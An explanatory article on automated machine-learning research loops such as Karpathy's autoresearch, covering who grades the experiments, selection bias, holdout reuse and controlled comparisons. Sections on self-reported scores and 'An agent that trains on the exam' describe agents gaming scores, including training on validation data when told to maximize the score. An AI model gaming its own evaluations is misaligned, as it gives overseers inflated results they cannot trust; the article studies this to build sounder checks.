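# Automated machine-learning research loops and the risks of an AI system grading its own experiments

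## How an automated research loop works and who grades it

In an automated research loop, an AI system proposes a machine-learning experiment, runs it, scores the result and uses the score to choose the next experiment. A person writes the instructions at the start and reads the outcome at the end. In between, the loop can run overnight or for weeks without anyone looking at the individual experiments.

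A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers to fit examples. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and training shifts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. Training does not settle other choices, such as how many layers the model has, how far the parameters move at each step (the learning rate), and which data the model sees. Researchers call the numerical choices hyperparameters. Running an experiment means changing one or more of these choices, training a model, and measuring it on examples it did not train on, since a model can do well on its training examples just by memorizing them. Researchers usually split these held-out examples into a validation set, which they use to compare candidates as they work, and a test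 set, which they save for one final measurement.

A coding agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run commands, can do every step of an automated research loop, because the hypothesis is a sentence, the intervention is a code edit, the experiment runs on a rented processor, and the outcome is a number in a log file. The generator is the model or agent that proposes and writes the experiment. The evaluator is whatever decides how good the result is, which can be a program, a dataset, another language model or a person.

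### A loop in three files

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees and later head of AI at Tesla, released the best-known example, *autoresearch*, in March 2026. It gives a coding agent a small language model to train on a single graphics processor (GPU). The human writes program.md, a page of plain-English instructions. The agent edits train.py, which holds the model, the training procedure and all their settings, and may change anything in it. Neither the human nor the agent changes prepare.py, which holds the data preparation, the fixed constants and the function that computes the score.

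In one of Karpathy's runs, the agent kept a change that halved the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, so that more updates fit into the available time. To test a change like this, the agent edits train.py, starts a training run that stops after five minutes, and reads the score. If the score beats the best so far, the agent commits the edit to the project's version history and builds the next idea on the edited file. If not, it rolls the file back. The remaining instructions, as summarized in *karpathy/autoresearch*, a programmer's notes on the code, are that the agent should try a few fixes if a run crashes, then give up on that run, and that it should never stop the loop or ask the human.

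The score is validation bits per byte, which measures how badly the held-out text surprises the model:

$$\text{val\_bpb} = \frac{1}{B \ln 2} \sum_i -\ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here the $x_i$ are the tokens (word pieces) of the validation text, $p$ is the probability the model assigned to each one, and $B$ is the length of the text in bytes. A lower score is better. Plain text takes 8 bits per byte to store, so a score near 1 means the model could in principle compress the text to about an eighth of its size. Dividing by bytes makes scores comparable between models with different vocabularies, because a model with a larger vocabulary predicts longer tokens and would look worse if the score were averaged per token.

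The five-minute budget allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night. It also makes the experiments comparable, since bigger models get no extra training time. One drawback, which Karpathy notes, is that results from different machines can't be compared. Another is that the loop favours whatever learns fastest in five minutes, which may not be what would perform best after five days.

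Most of the agent's ideas fail. It kept 15 of 83 experiments in one of Karpathy's charts, which Tan reproduces in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*. A larger version running on eight GPUs had kept 29 of 276 at the time. The later run that made the project famous found 20 improvements in about 700 experiments over two days, according to Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*. The individual gains are small. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, measured the starting code at about 0.991 bits per byte and put Karpathy's result at about 0.978 after fewer than 100 trials.

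Karpathy then applied the 20 changes together to a larger model, and its "time to GPT-2" fell by 11%. The nanochat *Leaderboard* defines this measure as the hours that eight GPUs need to train a model that outscores OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 on a set of 22 evaluations. This result is better evidence than any number from inside the loop, because neither the larger model nor the 22 evaluations were used to choose the changes.

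### From tuning knobs to rewriting the code

Critics reasonably told Karpathy that this was not new, since programs have chosen machine-learning experiments for well over a decade. Random search tries settings without regard to earlier scores. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores so far and picks the next setting where the model predicts an improvement. Neural architecture search extends this from settings to the network's layout. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes all these methods as working from a list of possible changes that a human fixes in advance, with separate components to propose, evaluate and select them.

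Language models made that list less restrictive. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems for discovering algorithms, used a language model to rewrite programs and an automatic score to choose which ones to keep. The first AI Scientist (2024) generated ideas, wrote code, ran experiments, interpreted the results and wrote the paper. AIDE treated machine-learning engineering as a search through versions of a program, and the AI Scientist's second version (2025) organized its experiments as a tree. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe this history in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* as a shift from fixed pipelines towards explicit search. By 2026 general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were good enough that a loop needed little code around them, which is why Karpathy's loop fits in three files.

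The newest systems give the language model still more control. In earlier ones, a separate program usually decided what to try next and called the model at set points to write or debug code. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to decide for itself when to analyse, revise, run or backtrack. The loops have also grown. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) covers 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video, which agents ran over 27 days on 16 GPUs. At the company Prime Intellect, two agents did about 10,000 runs in a contest to train a model in fewer steps, and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

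Language-model agents can do more than tune hyperparameters, but they do so less often than one might expect. Karpathy told critics that older architecture search is "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write arbitrary code and look things up on the internet. But the programmer's notes on autoresearch describe most of its changes as hyperparameter tweaks, and when Ferreira and colleagues gave classical optimizers and language models the same fourteen settings to tune, the classical methods did better. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 157 of 1,197 trials (13%) as attempts to change the architecture. They consider this a minimum, since agents assigned to other topics sometimes rewrote the program's structure too. They also report that the agents combined known techniques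 and invented nothing on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

### What one attempt passes to the next

Systems that use AI to search for better models can differ greatly in what information from earlier attempts is available to each new one.

In single-shot generation, the model may reason at length, but it writes only one solution and never receives a scored result.

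Best-of-$k$ sampling makes $k$ independent attempts and keeps the one with the best score. No attempt uses the results of earlier ones, so the score affects only the final selection.

Greedy improvement starts each attempt from the best version so far, sometimes with a log of earlier failures, and accepts a change only if the score goes up. Autoresearch works this way, as did the agent that Safdar and Saadeldin left to work alone on an image-recognition problem for ten weeks. They attribute much of the agent's tendency to avoid bold changes to this rule, because it rejects a redesign that needs three more fixes before it raises the score. A single early idea produced about 80% of the accuracy gain on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark. Dozens of later attempts achieved very little until the humans gave the agent access to published research and made several other changes, so it's unclear which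 change helped. These findings come from one run of one agent.

Tree search keeps several lines of work open and can go back to an old one when the current one stalls. It carries forward a map of the branches with their scores. In Arbor, the system that Jin and colleagues built, each node of the tree holds a hypothesis, a summary of the lessons from the evidence, and a pointer to the code and results. A long-running coordinator decides which branch to extend or prune, and short-lived agents each test one hypothesis in a separate copy of the code. When a result comes back, the coordinator also writes the lesson into the parent nodes, so that a failure on one branch can inform work on another.

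Evolutionary search maintains a population of programs. The language model receives one or more high-scoring programs as parents and writes a variation, and the search keeps or discards programs according to their scores. It carries forward the parents' code and scores but usually keeps no record of why a program failed.

A score alone also gives the next round little information. *AutoSFT* (2026), a loop that searches for better training data, returns the benchmark scores along with the individual questions the model got wrong, the course of the training run and a comparison with earlier rounds. Every round restarts from the same base model with the same cap on training data, so a difference between two rounds must come from the data or from chance. Ning and colleagues also feed back failures. Of their 1,197 trials, 45 counted as improvements, 592 ran properly without improving anything,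 and the other 560 crashed, ran over a limit or missed a required accuracy.

In one turn recorded in *Athanor* (2026), a system for research on the later stages of language-model training, an agent twelve hours into its work compared its model's answers from before training with those after 25 steps. It counted the answers that had got stuck repeating themselves, treating an answer as probably repetitive if its ending compressed to under 15% of its original length. It then read the training software's code and replaced the part that generates practice answers, so that a quarter of them would be generated without randomness. It cut its set of logic puzzles down to the smaller ones, stopped the running training job, and continued training with the new code. These changes went beyond choosing from a fixed list of hyperparameters, and the agent made them midway through the experiment based on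 its own reading of the results.

The important document for checking such work later is the trace log, the full record of what an agent planned, ran and observed, including the attempts it discarded. Public leaderboards don't include one. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the 77 records in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and found four that credit an AI agent, each alongside a human. Outsiders don't know how many failed attempts came before these four records, what they cost, or how closely the humans guided the agents.

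### Four graders and one bug

Suppose an agent trains a program to recognize animals in photographs and tests it on 1,000 held-out photos. The program gets 820 right, so its accuracy on the full set is 82%. But the agent's evaluation script contains a line, left over from debugging, that skips every photo on which the program's confidence is low. The script skips 150 photos, only 20 of which the program gets right, so it counts 800 correct answers out of 850 and reports an accuracy of 94%.

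If the loop relies on a self-reported score, one that the generator's own code computes and the generator passes on, it logs 94% as the score to beat. In later rounds, a change that makes the program less confident on hard photos causes the script to skip more of them, which raises the score again, so the loop favors changes that exploit the bug. This is score gaming, which means raising the measured score without improving what it should measure, and it can happen without anyone intending to cheat.

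An external score comes from code and data that the generator can neither see nor change. Here, a separate program would load the trained model, run it on all 1,000 photos, compare the answers with labels the agent never had, and return 82%. The bug in the agent's script would not affect this score. But external scoring protects only against errors on the agent's side. If the debugging line were in the external program, every candidate would get an inflated score that everyone trusted.

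A language-model judge is a language model that rates outputs, code or papers, or chooses between them. The first AI Scientist used one to review its papers. The judge's assessment of the 94% depends first on what it is given. It cannot find the bug from a well-written summary. If it is given the script, it may flag the skipped photos, or it may accept the line as sensible data cleaning. This is a particular concern when the judge and the generator are the same model or closely related, because a model prone to writing the line may also be prone to accepting it. That would be a shared blind spot, an error that the generator makes and the evaluator misses for the same reason. A judge may also show self-preference, a tendency to rate its own model's output higher than its quality warrants.

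A person could catch the bug in a minute by asking why the script counted 850 photos when there were 1,000. But checking one night's hundred runs, at ten minutes each, would take about seventeen hours. People also don't reliably notice bugs in code they work on. The NanoGPT speedrun code is public and dozens of people have worked on it, yet for months none of them noticed that the compiled program was ignoring one of its settings. Station, one of the AI agents that METR counted, found the bug.

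Real loops mix these graders, so a loop's label can mislead. In Autoresearch, the scoring function sits in a file the agent must not edit, but the agent's own train.py calls that function and prints the score, so the scoring is less external than it looks. As the programmer's notes point out, the written instructions forbid the agent from lifting the time limit or tampering with the evaluation, but nothing technical prevents it. The notes conclude that instructions are enough for this setup with Claude, but that is one reader's impression, not a test result. Ning and colleagues built a stricter version. Their agents cannot report their own running time, because a script outside the editable code measures it. For one language-model task, a protected program also extracts the score from the log, so an agent gains nothing by printing a better number.

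The set-up that Du and colleagues use follows MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past contests on the data-science site Kaggle. While the agent works, it builds its own validation and uses the scores to guide its search. At the end, a separate program grades the final submission on hidden labels. Because leaked data can inflate the agent's own scores, Du and colleagues also give it a tool for striking out results it no longer trusts, which leaves the agent to check its own scores until the final grading.

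The same dependence applies when people use these loops on ordinary software. Karpathy has claimed that agents can work on "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate", which includes a program's speed. But a change can make a program faster by stopping it from working correctly. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used such a loop to speed up existing code, and the programmer Simon Willison judged that this would have been impossible without a thorough existing set of tests.

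Even when the score is external and free of bugs, a change can improve it by luck. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the success of Karpathy's pattern to its clear signal, since the validation loss either went down or it didn't. It is less clear whether a lower loss means the idea was better. Two training runs of identical code will differ slightly if they start from different random numbers, and the keep-or-discard rule can't distinguish a better idea from a luckier start. In Karpathy's chart of 83 experiments, the last change the agent kept was to switch the random seed, which fixes those random numbers, from 42 to 137.

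This is why a second set of held-out data is needed. Jin and colleagues define the task with two evaluators. The agent can consult $\mathcal{E}_{dev}$ as often as it likes, while $\mathcal{E}_{test}$ measures whether a gain carries over to data that did not guide the search. The difference between the two scores is the generalization gap. Arbor accepts a candidate as its new best version only if the candidate also improves on $\mathcal{E}_{test}$, a much stricter rule than Karpathy's. But because the test data are used in every such decision, they are no longer quite untouched when the final score is calculated. Statisticians can estimate with some precision how much a score inflates when a loop consults it hundreds of times and keeps the best result.

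## What statistics predicts when the best of many experiments is kept

Suppose an image classifier labels 80% of photographs correctly in the long run, and a loop scores it on a validation set of 1,000. The score will rarely come out at exactly 80%, because those photos may happen to suit the classifier a little better or worse than photos in general. The typical size of the miss, called the standard error, is

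$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.0126,$$

or about 1.3 percentage points. A single score is about as likely to be too high as too low, so on average it is right.

Suppose the loop produces 100 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner's lead is then due to luck. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest of $k$ scores lies on average $\kappa_k$ standard errors above the true accuracy, where $\kappa_k$ is about 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. With a standard error of 1.26 points, the best of 100 scores is on average about $2.51 \times 1.26 \approx 3.2$ points too high. The recorded score would be about 83.2%, but the classifier would still score 80% on average on new photos.

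This is selection bias, the inflation that comes from reporting the best of several noisy scores as if it were the only one. It occurs even when the code is correct and nobody cheats. It grows slowly with the number of candidates (1.9 points for the best of 10, 4.1 for the best of 1,000) and shrinks with the square root of the validation set's size, so four times as many photos would halve it.

### Candidates that make the same mistakes

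Independent errors are a poor description of a real loop, where most candidates are edits of one another and tend to fail on the same photos. To allow for this, split each candidate's error into a part that all candidates share and a part of its own. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation $r$, the candidate's own part has variance $(1-r)\sigma^2$. The shared part moves every score up or down together, so it has no influence on which candidate wins, and it averages out to zero. Only the candidate's own part produces selection bias:

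$$\text{expected inflation} = \kappa_k \, \sigma \sqrt{1-r}.$$

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured the similarity of 66 classifiers for ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if they had made their mistakes independently. For equally accurate models, those figures imply a correlation of $(0.85-0.62)/(1-0.62) \approx 0.6$, which would cut the inflation in the example from 3.2 points to 2.0. A correlation of 0.9, which seems plausible for small edits to one program, would cut it to 1.0 points.

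Real candidates also differ in quality, so the winner is usually part good and part lucky. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for the split. If the candidates' true accuracies have standard deviation $s$ and the errors specific to each candidate's score have standard deviation $e$, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$. If $s$ is 0.5 points and $e$ is 0.8 points, the value for 1,000 photos and a correlation of 0.6, the real share is 28%. The best of 100 would still be the right one to pick, but its lead over the average candidate would shrink from about 2.4 points on the validation set to about 0.7 on new photos.

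Keep-or-discard loops compare each new candidate with the current best version, so noise in the comparison can also let harmful edits through. If an edit lowers the true score by one point and the comparison has a standard error of one point, the edit will pass about 16% of the time, and when it passes, it will show an average gain of about half a point. A log of many such accepted edits would show steady progress while the model got worse.

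Hu and Tang observed this on a small scale. They had Qwen language models, most of them small, rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type or solving school mathematics problems. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop adopted the best one if it beat the current instructions. They measured the real effect on 600 questions that the loop never used for selection. The first rewrite often helped, because the starting instructions were only one sentence. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, were real improvements.

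In a preregistered follow-up, loops that selected on the same 16 questions throughout ended with scores 13 to 20 points too high. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Running an agent to answer each question can be expensive, which is a reason to use sets much smaller than image benchmarks. With 16-question validation sets, two widely used instruction optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2, overstated their gains by 26 and 7 points respectively.

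However, inflated scores did not always mean wasted work. A larger selection set led to better final instructions on the question-sorting task but not on the mathematics. None of the stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tried beat simply keeping any version that scored better, when compared over a whole run. A possible reason is that reusing a validation set already makes it harder for later candidates to be accepted. If the current best version was accepted partly by luck, its score stays inflated, and later candidates have to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their results are consistent with it, but they did not isolate it as the cause.

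The simplest remedy is to leave the loop unchanged and measure its progress separately. When Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh questions, the average bias disappeared. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, which is more than the gain reported for many loops.

### Choosing the next experiment from the last score

The arithmetic so far applies when the full list of candidates is fixed before anyone sees a score. A research loop uses earlier scores to choose later candidates, which statisticians call adaptive data analysis. With $k$ models and $n$ validation examples, the largest error grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$ for a fixed list, but in the worst case adaptive choices can make it grow much faster, as $\sqrt{k/n}$.

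Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on competition leaderboards in which the attacker predicts several thousand hidden yes-or-no labels without any machine learning. The attacker submits $k$ lists of random guesses, discards every list that scores below 50%, and lets the remaining lists vote on each label. Each remaining list agrees with the hidden labels very slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these slight advantages.

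With 4,000 labels and 400 random lists, the best single list would score about 52%, and the vote about 57%. With 1,600 lists, the best single list would still score under 53%, but the vote would reach 64%. On new labels both would score 50%. A single adaptive step is enough to inflate the vote's score this much, since only the final submission depends on earlier scores.

Reusing held-out data can inflate scores even when nobody is trying to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 measurements. The labels were random coin flips, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst looked for measurements that correlated with the label in the training data and kept only those that also correlated in the held-out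 data, which looks like good practice. A classifier that combined 500 of these measurements scored over 63% on the same held-out data.

An agent that accumulates twenty edits because each one slightly raised the validation score is doing something similar, though much milder. So it mattered that Karpathy tested his twenty changes together on a larger model with other evaluations.

### Two ways to ration the validation data

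The obvious defence is to collect new held-out data for every decision, which few people can afford. Dwork and colleagues designed a holdout that an analyst can reuse, by restricting what each use gives away. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm computes its score on both the training data and the held-out data.
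2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold (0.04 in their experiments), give or take some random noise, the algorithm returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the model is not badly overfitted.
3. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

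The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques that keep an output from depending much on any single record. An analyst who learns almost nothing about individual held-out examples is unlikely to overfit to them. The number of questions the algorithm can answer safely grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them draw on the budget. On the coin-flip data, the algorithm kept the reported accuracy within its tolerance of the true accuracy, and when Dwork and colleagues planted twenty measurements that did carry a signal, the analyst still found a good classifier. But they ran these experiments with less noise than their proof requires, so the guarantee does not strictly cover them.

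Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler and closer to what research loops already do. It releases a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the submitter cannot tell whether the submission narrowly missed or did much worse. This hides which random lists did slightly better than average, which the voting attack needs to know. The Ladder's worst-case error is on the order of $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$, so it rises only slowly with the number of submissions. When Blum and Hardt rescored 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest with the Ladder, the rankings hardly changed.

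The Ladder paper also suggests that its algorithm explains why reusing held-out data often does less harm than the theory allows. An analyst who uses the data only to check whether the latest model beats the previous best by a clear margin is effectively running the Ladder by hand. Autoresearch does something similar, but it requires no margin, and its agent reads the exact score of every experiment, including the ones it discards.

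### Old benchmarks that still work

If the worst case were typical, the standard image benchmarks should have stopped being informative years ago. Researchers had been tuning models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, and even had two graduate students stand in for CIFAR-10's paid labellers. Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

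The pattern of the drop in accuracy doesn't fit overfitting. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. The newest models lost the least accuracy, even though they had had the most opportunity to adapt to the old images. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder.

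Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of harder images by using Kaggle contests. Kaggle usually splits its test data at random and shows contestants their score on only one part until the contest ends. Across 120 contests, some with tens of thousands of submissions, the visible and hidden scores agreed closely, typically to within one percentage point even among top submissions. Most of the exceptions had a defect, such as a split that was not really random, a visible test set of 90 examples, or about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. For contests scored on accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least about 10,000 test examples.

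More recent studies of automatic tuning have found similar results. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and deliberately tuned hyperparameters on the test set. This inflated scores slightly on every benchmark, but the ranking of the models barely changed as long as every model was treated the same way. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) checked whether searches ended with settings worse than ones they had already tried. About 60% of runs did not, but some of the others ended with settings worse than the defaults.

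These results are more reassuring about benchmarks than about loops. Fregonara and colleagues chose each winner from 30 random settings, so their experiment measures selection from a fixed list, not adaptive choice. Their result about rankings also depends on every competitor having had the same number of tries. That condition fails when a loop's best version is compared with its starting point, because the best version was picked from several hundred tries and the starting point had only one.

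Similarity between models and the habit of keeping a change only if it improves the score probably each explain part of the puzzle. A third explanation is that successful machine-learning ideas can be described briefly. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) proposed estimating overfitting from the length of the description that an expert would need to rebuild a model, if the expert knew the field but had learned nothing from the benchmark. This is hard to test with human researchers because nobody can make them forget what they have seen, whereas AI agents start each new session without memories of the last one.

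### Counting what the agent could have learned

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used this property to test the idea on research agents. Their starting point is a bound that follows from earlier work by Dwork and others. Suppose that everything an agent has learned from the validation data is one message out of a set $\mathcal{M}$ of possible messages, and that someone fixed this set before looking at the data. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for every message $m$ and the model $h_m$ that it leads to:

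$$\left| \hat{R}(h_m) - R(h_m) \right| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the error rate on the $n$ validation examples, and $R$ is the true error rate on unlimited data of the same kind.

The proof starts with one model chosen without looking at the validation data. The chance that its score differs from its true performance by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Running the agent once for each possible message, whether or not the real data would produce it, gives a list of at most $|\mathcal{M}|$ models that does not depend on the validation data. The chance that at least one of them is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $|\mathcal{M}|$ times the single-model bound, and setting that product equal to $\delta$ gives the formula. The agent's actual model is on the list, so the bound covers it however the agent adapted.

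An agent can overfit only to what it has found out. Each extra bit of feedback doubles the number of possible messages, but the formula uses only the logarithm of that number, so the margin widens slowly.

Bertran and colleagues simplified the Ladder so that after each experiment the agent receives one bit, which tells it only whether its model beat the best so far. They allow at most 50 queries, stop after 7 improvements, and use 5,000 validation examples. They require 95% confidence overall and divide the 5% chance of error equally among the seven possible improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. By improvement number $j$, histories can differ only in which of the other 49 queries were the remaining $j-1$ improvements, so the number of possible histories is $\binom{49}{j-1}$.

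| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1,906,884 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

The last row has about 14 million possible histories, yet the margin has less than doubled. If the agent instead saw its exact accuracy after each of the 50 experiments, each answer could take 5,001 values, and the same formula would give a margin of roughly 20 points. That margin is an upper limit on the error rather than a forecast of it, but a limit this wide guarantees very little for a loop like autoresearch. The guarantee also requires choosing the limits of 50 and 7 before the run, because choosing them afterwards to suit the result uses the data again.

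### Can a stranger rebuild the model from 32 tokens?

Bertran and colleagues tested the idea on eight tasks: predicting income from census records, classifying synthetic gene data, judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognizing images in CIFAR-10 and in ImageNet, generating images, modelling text, and predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. All the agents were Claude Opus models running in Claude Code. Their instructions, headed "autoresearch", describe essentially the same loop as Karpathy's, including the order never to stop.

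In the main experiment, an explorer agent worked for up to several hundred rounds and received a validation score after each. Whenever it set a new best score, a compressor agent read its records and described the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A reproducer agent then had to build the model from scratch, using this description and the training data. It had no access to the explorer's code or notes, or to any validation data. One description for CIFAR-10 lists the layers of a small network, the learning rate, the batch size and little else.

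The reproducers matched 38 of the 41 new bests from 32-token descriptions, and the same number from 64-token ones. The three failures were two ImageNet models and one CIFAR-10 model. The explorer's scores on a further held-out set, which no agent saw, also stayed close to its validation scores on all eight tasks. The reproducers needed the descriptions to get these results. When Bertran and colleagues tried a blank description on six tasks, the reproducers got only about as far as the explorer's first attempt. In the text-modelling task, a strategy with about 30 non-default choices still worked when its description was compressed to 16 tokens. At 8 tokens, the description lost the batch size and two details of the architecture, and performance collapsed.

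The test for a match was loose, however. A reproducer passed if its result was no more than 5% worse than the explorer's in relative terms, so if the explorer's classifier had 94% accuracy, anything above about 89.3% would pass. Karpathy's loop improved its score by only about 1.3%, so a reproducer could miss that entire gain and still pass. The experiment is good evidence that large improvements come from short, general ideas, but it can't show whether the small, late ones are real.

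The experiment with one-bit feedback avoids this weakness. Bertran and colleagues ran the explorers again on all eight tasks, three times each, and told them only whether each model was a new best. On the unseen held-out data, these agents matched or slightly outperformed those given full scores. The agents with full scores had apparently made little use of the exact numbers, perhaps because the changes that mattered were large enough to show up as a yes or no.

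For the five classification tasks, a tighter version of the bound gave margins of about 0.6 to 2.5 points, depending on the task and the stage of the run. Validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, and every difference fell within its margin. In some runs, the interval around a late model lay entirely above the interval around an early one, which shows that the agent made real progress.

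### An agent that trains on the exam

Bertran and colleagues tried to make agents overfit, because an explanation for why agents don't overfit should fail when they do. They put the validation examples and labels in the agent's workspace, told the agent that its sole objective was to maximize the validation score, and added that past agents had done very well on this exact task. On five of the tasks they also shrank the validation set (for CIFAR-10, from 5,000 images to 200), and on two they corrupted some of the labels so that memorizing them would raise the validation score.

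On every task, the agents found that training on the validation data was the best way to raise the score. Some mixed it into the training set, and others finished with a round of training on it alone. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data.

Reproducers with 128-token descriptions could not match any of these 38 models to within 5%. They also failed on 6 of the 64 checkpoints that had not overfitted by this definition. Failure to reproduce therefore detected every case of overfitting, with a false-alarm rate of 9%.

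This test is less demanding than its thresholds make it look. A reproducer without the validation data can't train on it, so its score will usually be close to the model's true performance. If the inflated score is more than 10% above that level, a gap of more than 5% between the inflated and reproduced scores is almost certain. The smaller overfitting that selection bias produces in a typical loop would fall below both thresholds. Anyone with untouched data can score the model on it directly, as Bertran and colleagues did to decide which checkpoints had overfitted. Reproduction is most useful as a check for gross exploitation when no untouched data remains.

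### A correct score and a closed channel

Every formula in this section assumes that the scoring code is correct. The evaluation script in the earlier example skipped hard photos and reported 94% instead of 82%. The bound limits the difference between a validation score and the score the same code would produce on unlimited new photos. The bug would affect both scores, so with enough photos the bound would give a narrow interval around 94%. *AIRA_2* (2026), which describes a research agent for Kaggle-style tasks, attributes the generalization gap in such tasks to both gamed self-reported scores and reuse of the validation set, and adds that bugs can also inflate scores. The statistics in this section account only for the reuse.

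The bound also applies to one trained model, but a research loop often produces a recipe for training others, and a recipe can win through a lucky random seed. The arithmetic is the same as before, with the spread between runs of one recipe replacing the standard error, but only repeated runs help here, not a larger validation set. The reproducers in Bertran and colleagues' experiment retrained every model from scratch, which would in principle expose a lucky run, but again only if luck had improved the result by more than 5%.

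The other assumption is that the agent learns about the validation data only through the permitted feedback. In the main experiments, Bertran and colleagues enforced this by keeping the validation examples out of the agent's workspace. In autoresearch, the agent's own program runs the scoring function, so the agent could read the validation text. Counting bits of feedback would not measure what it learned that way.

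A language model can also know some of the validation data before the experiment begins. Most of the eight datasets have been public for years, and Claude may have seen parts of them in its original training. Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this mattered. The explorers improved gradually rather than starting with their best model, and the reproducers did worse when the description became too short. Bertran and colleagues also banned pretrained models for ImageNet, since those might have learned from the validation images. None of this rules out partial memorization, and they suggest repeating the experiment on data collected after the model's training ended.

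## Controlled comparisons of loops, repeated sampling and single attempts

A research loop that runs for three days will almost always end with a better result than a single attempt, but so will the best of three days of independent attempts. To show that the loop's feedback helps, an experimenter has to compare the loop with repeated sampling, giving both the same language model and the same compute and grading both with an external score. The experimenter also has to repeat the comparison with several random seeds, because any one run can be lucky.

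Equal compute is hard to define because a loop has to wait for one result before it plans the next experiment, while independent attempts can all run at once. Sampling therefore has an advantage when the budget is set in hours, but not when it is set in processor time. The prompts also have to match, because if only one method gets expert hints, the comparison mostly measures the effect of the hints. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran an evolutionary search program called ShinkaEvolve on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with its default prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three runs with a plain description of the problem.

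Public leaderboards break most of these rules. *Praxist* (2026), which tests a research agent on the 75 Kaggle contests of MLE-bench, reports its results separately from the benchmark's public leaderboard because the entries there were run under different conventions. The paper's own figures come from one pass through the benchmark per configuration, so they don't show how much a second pass would differ.

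### Eight attempts instead of one

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) also gave early evidence of how much repeated attempts alone can help. It measured how often an agent's submission would have won a medal, which requires placing in the top 10% of a very large contest or the top 40% of a small one. OpenAI's o1-preview, working inside the search program AIDE, won a medal in 16.9% of contests with one attempt and in 34.1% with eight. That doubling is still informative, although the models are long obsolete and *The FM Agent* (October 2025) reported medals in 43.56% of the same contests.

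The figure for eight attempts needs care. If $c$ out of $n$ recorded runs won a medal, the chance that $k$ runs drawn from them include at least one winner is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

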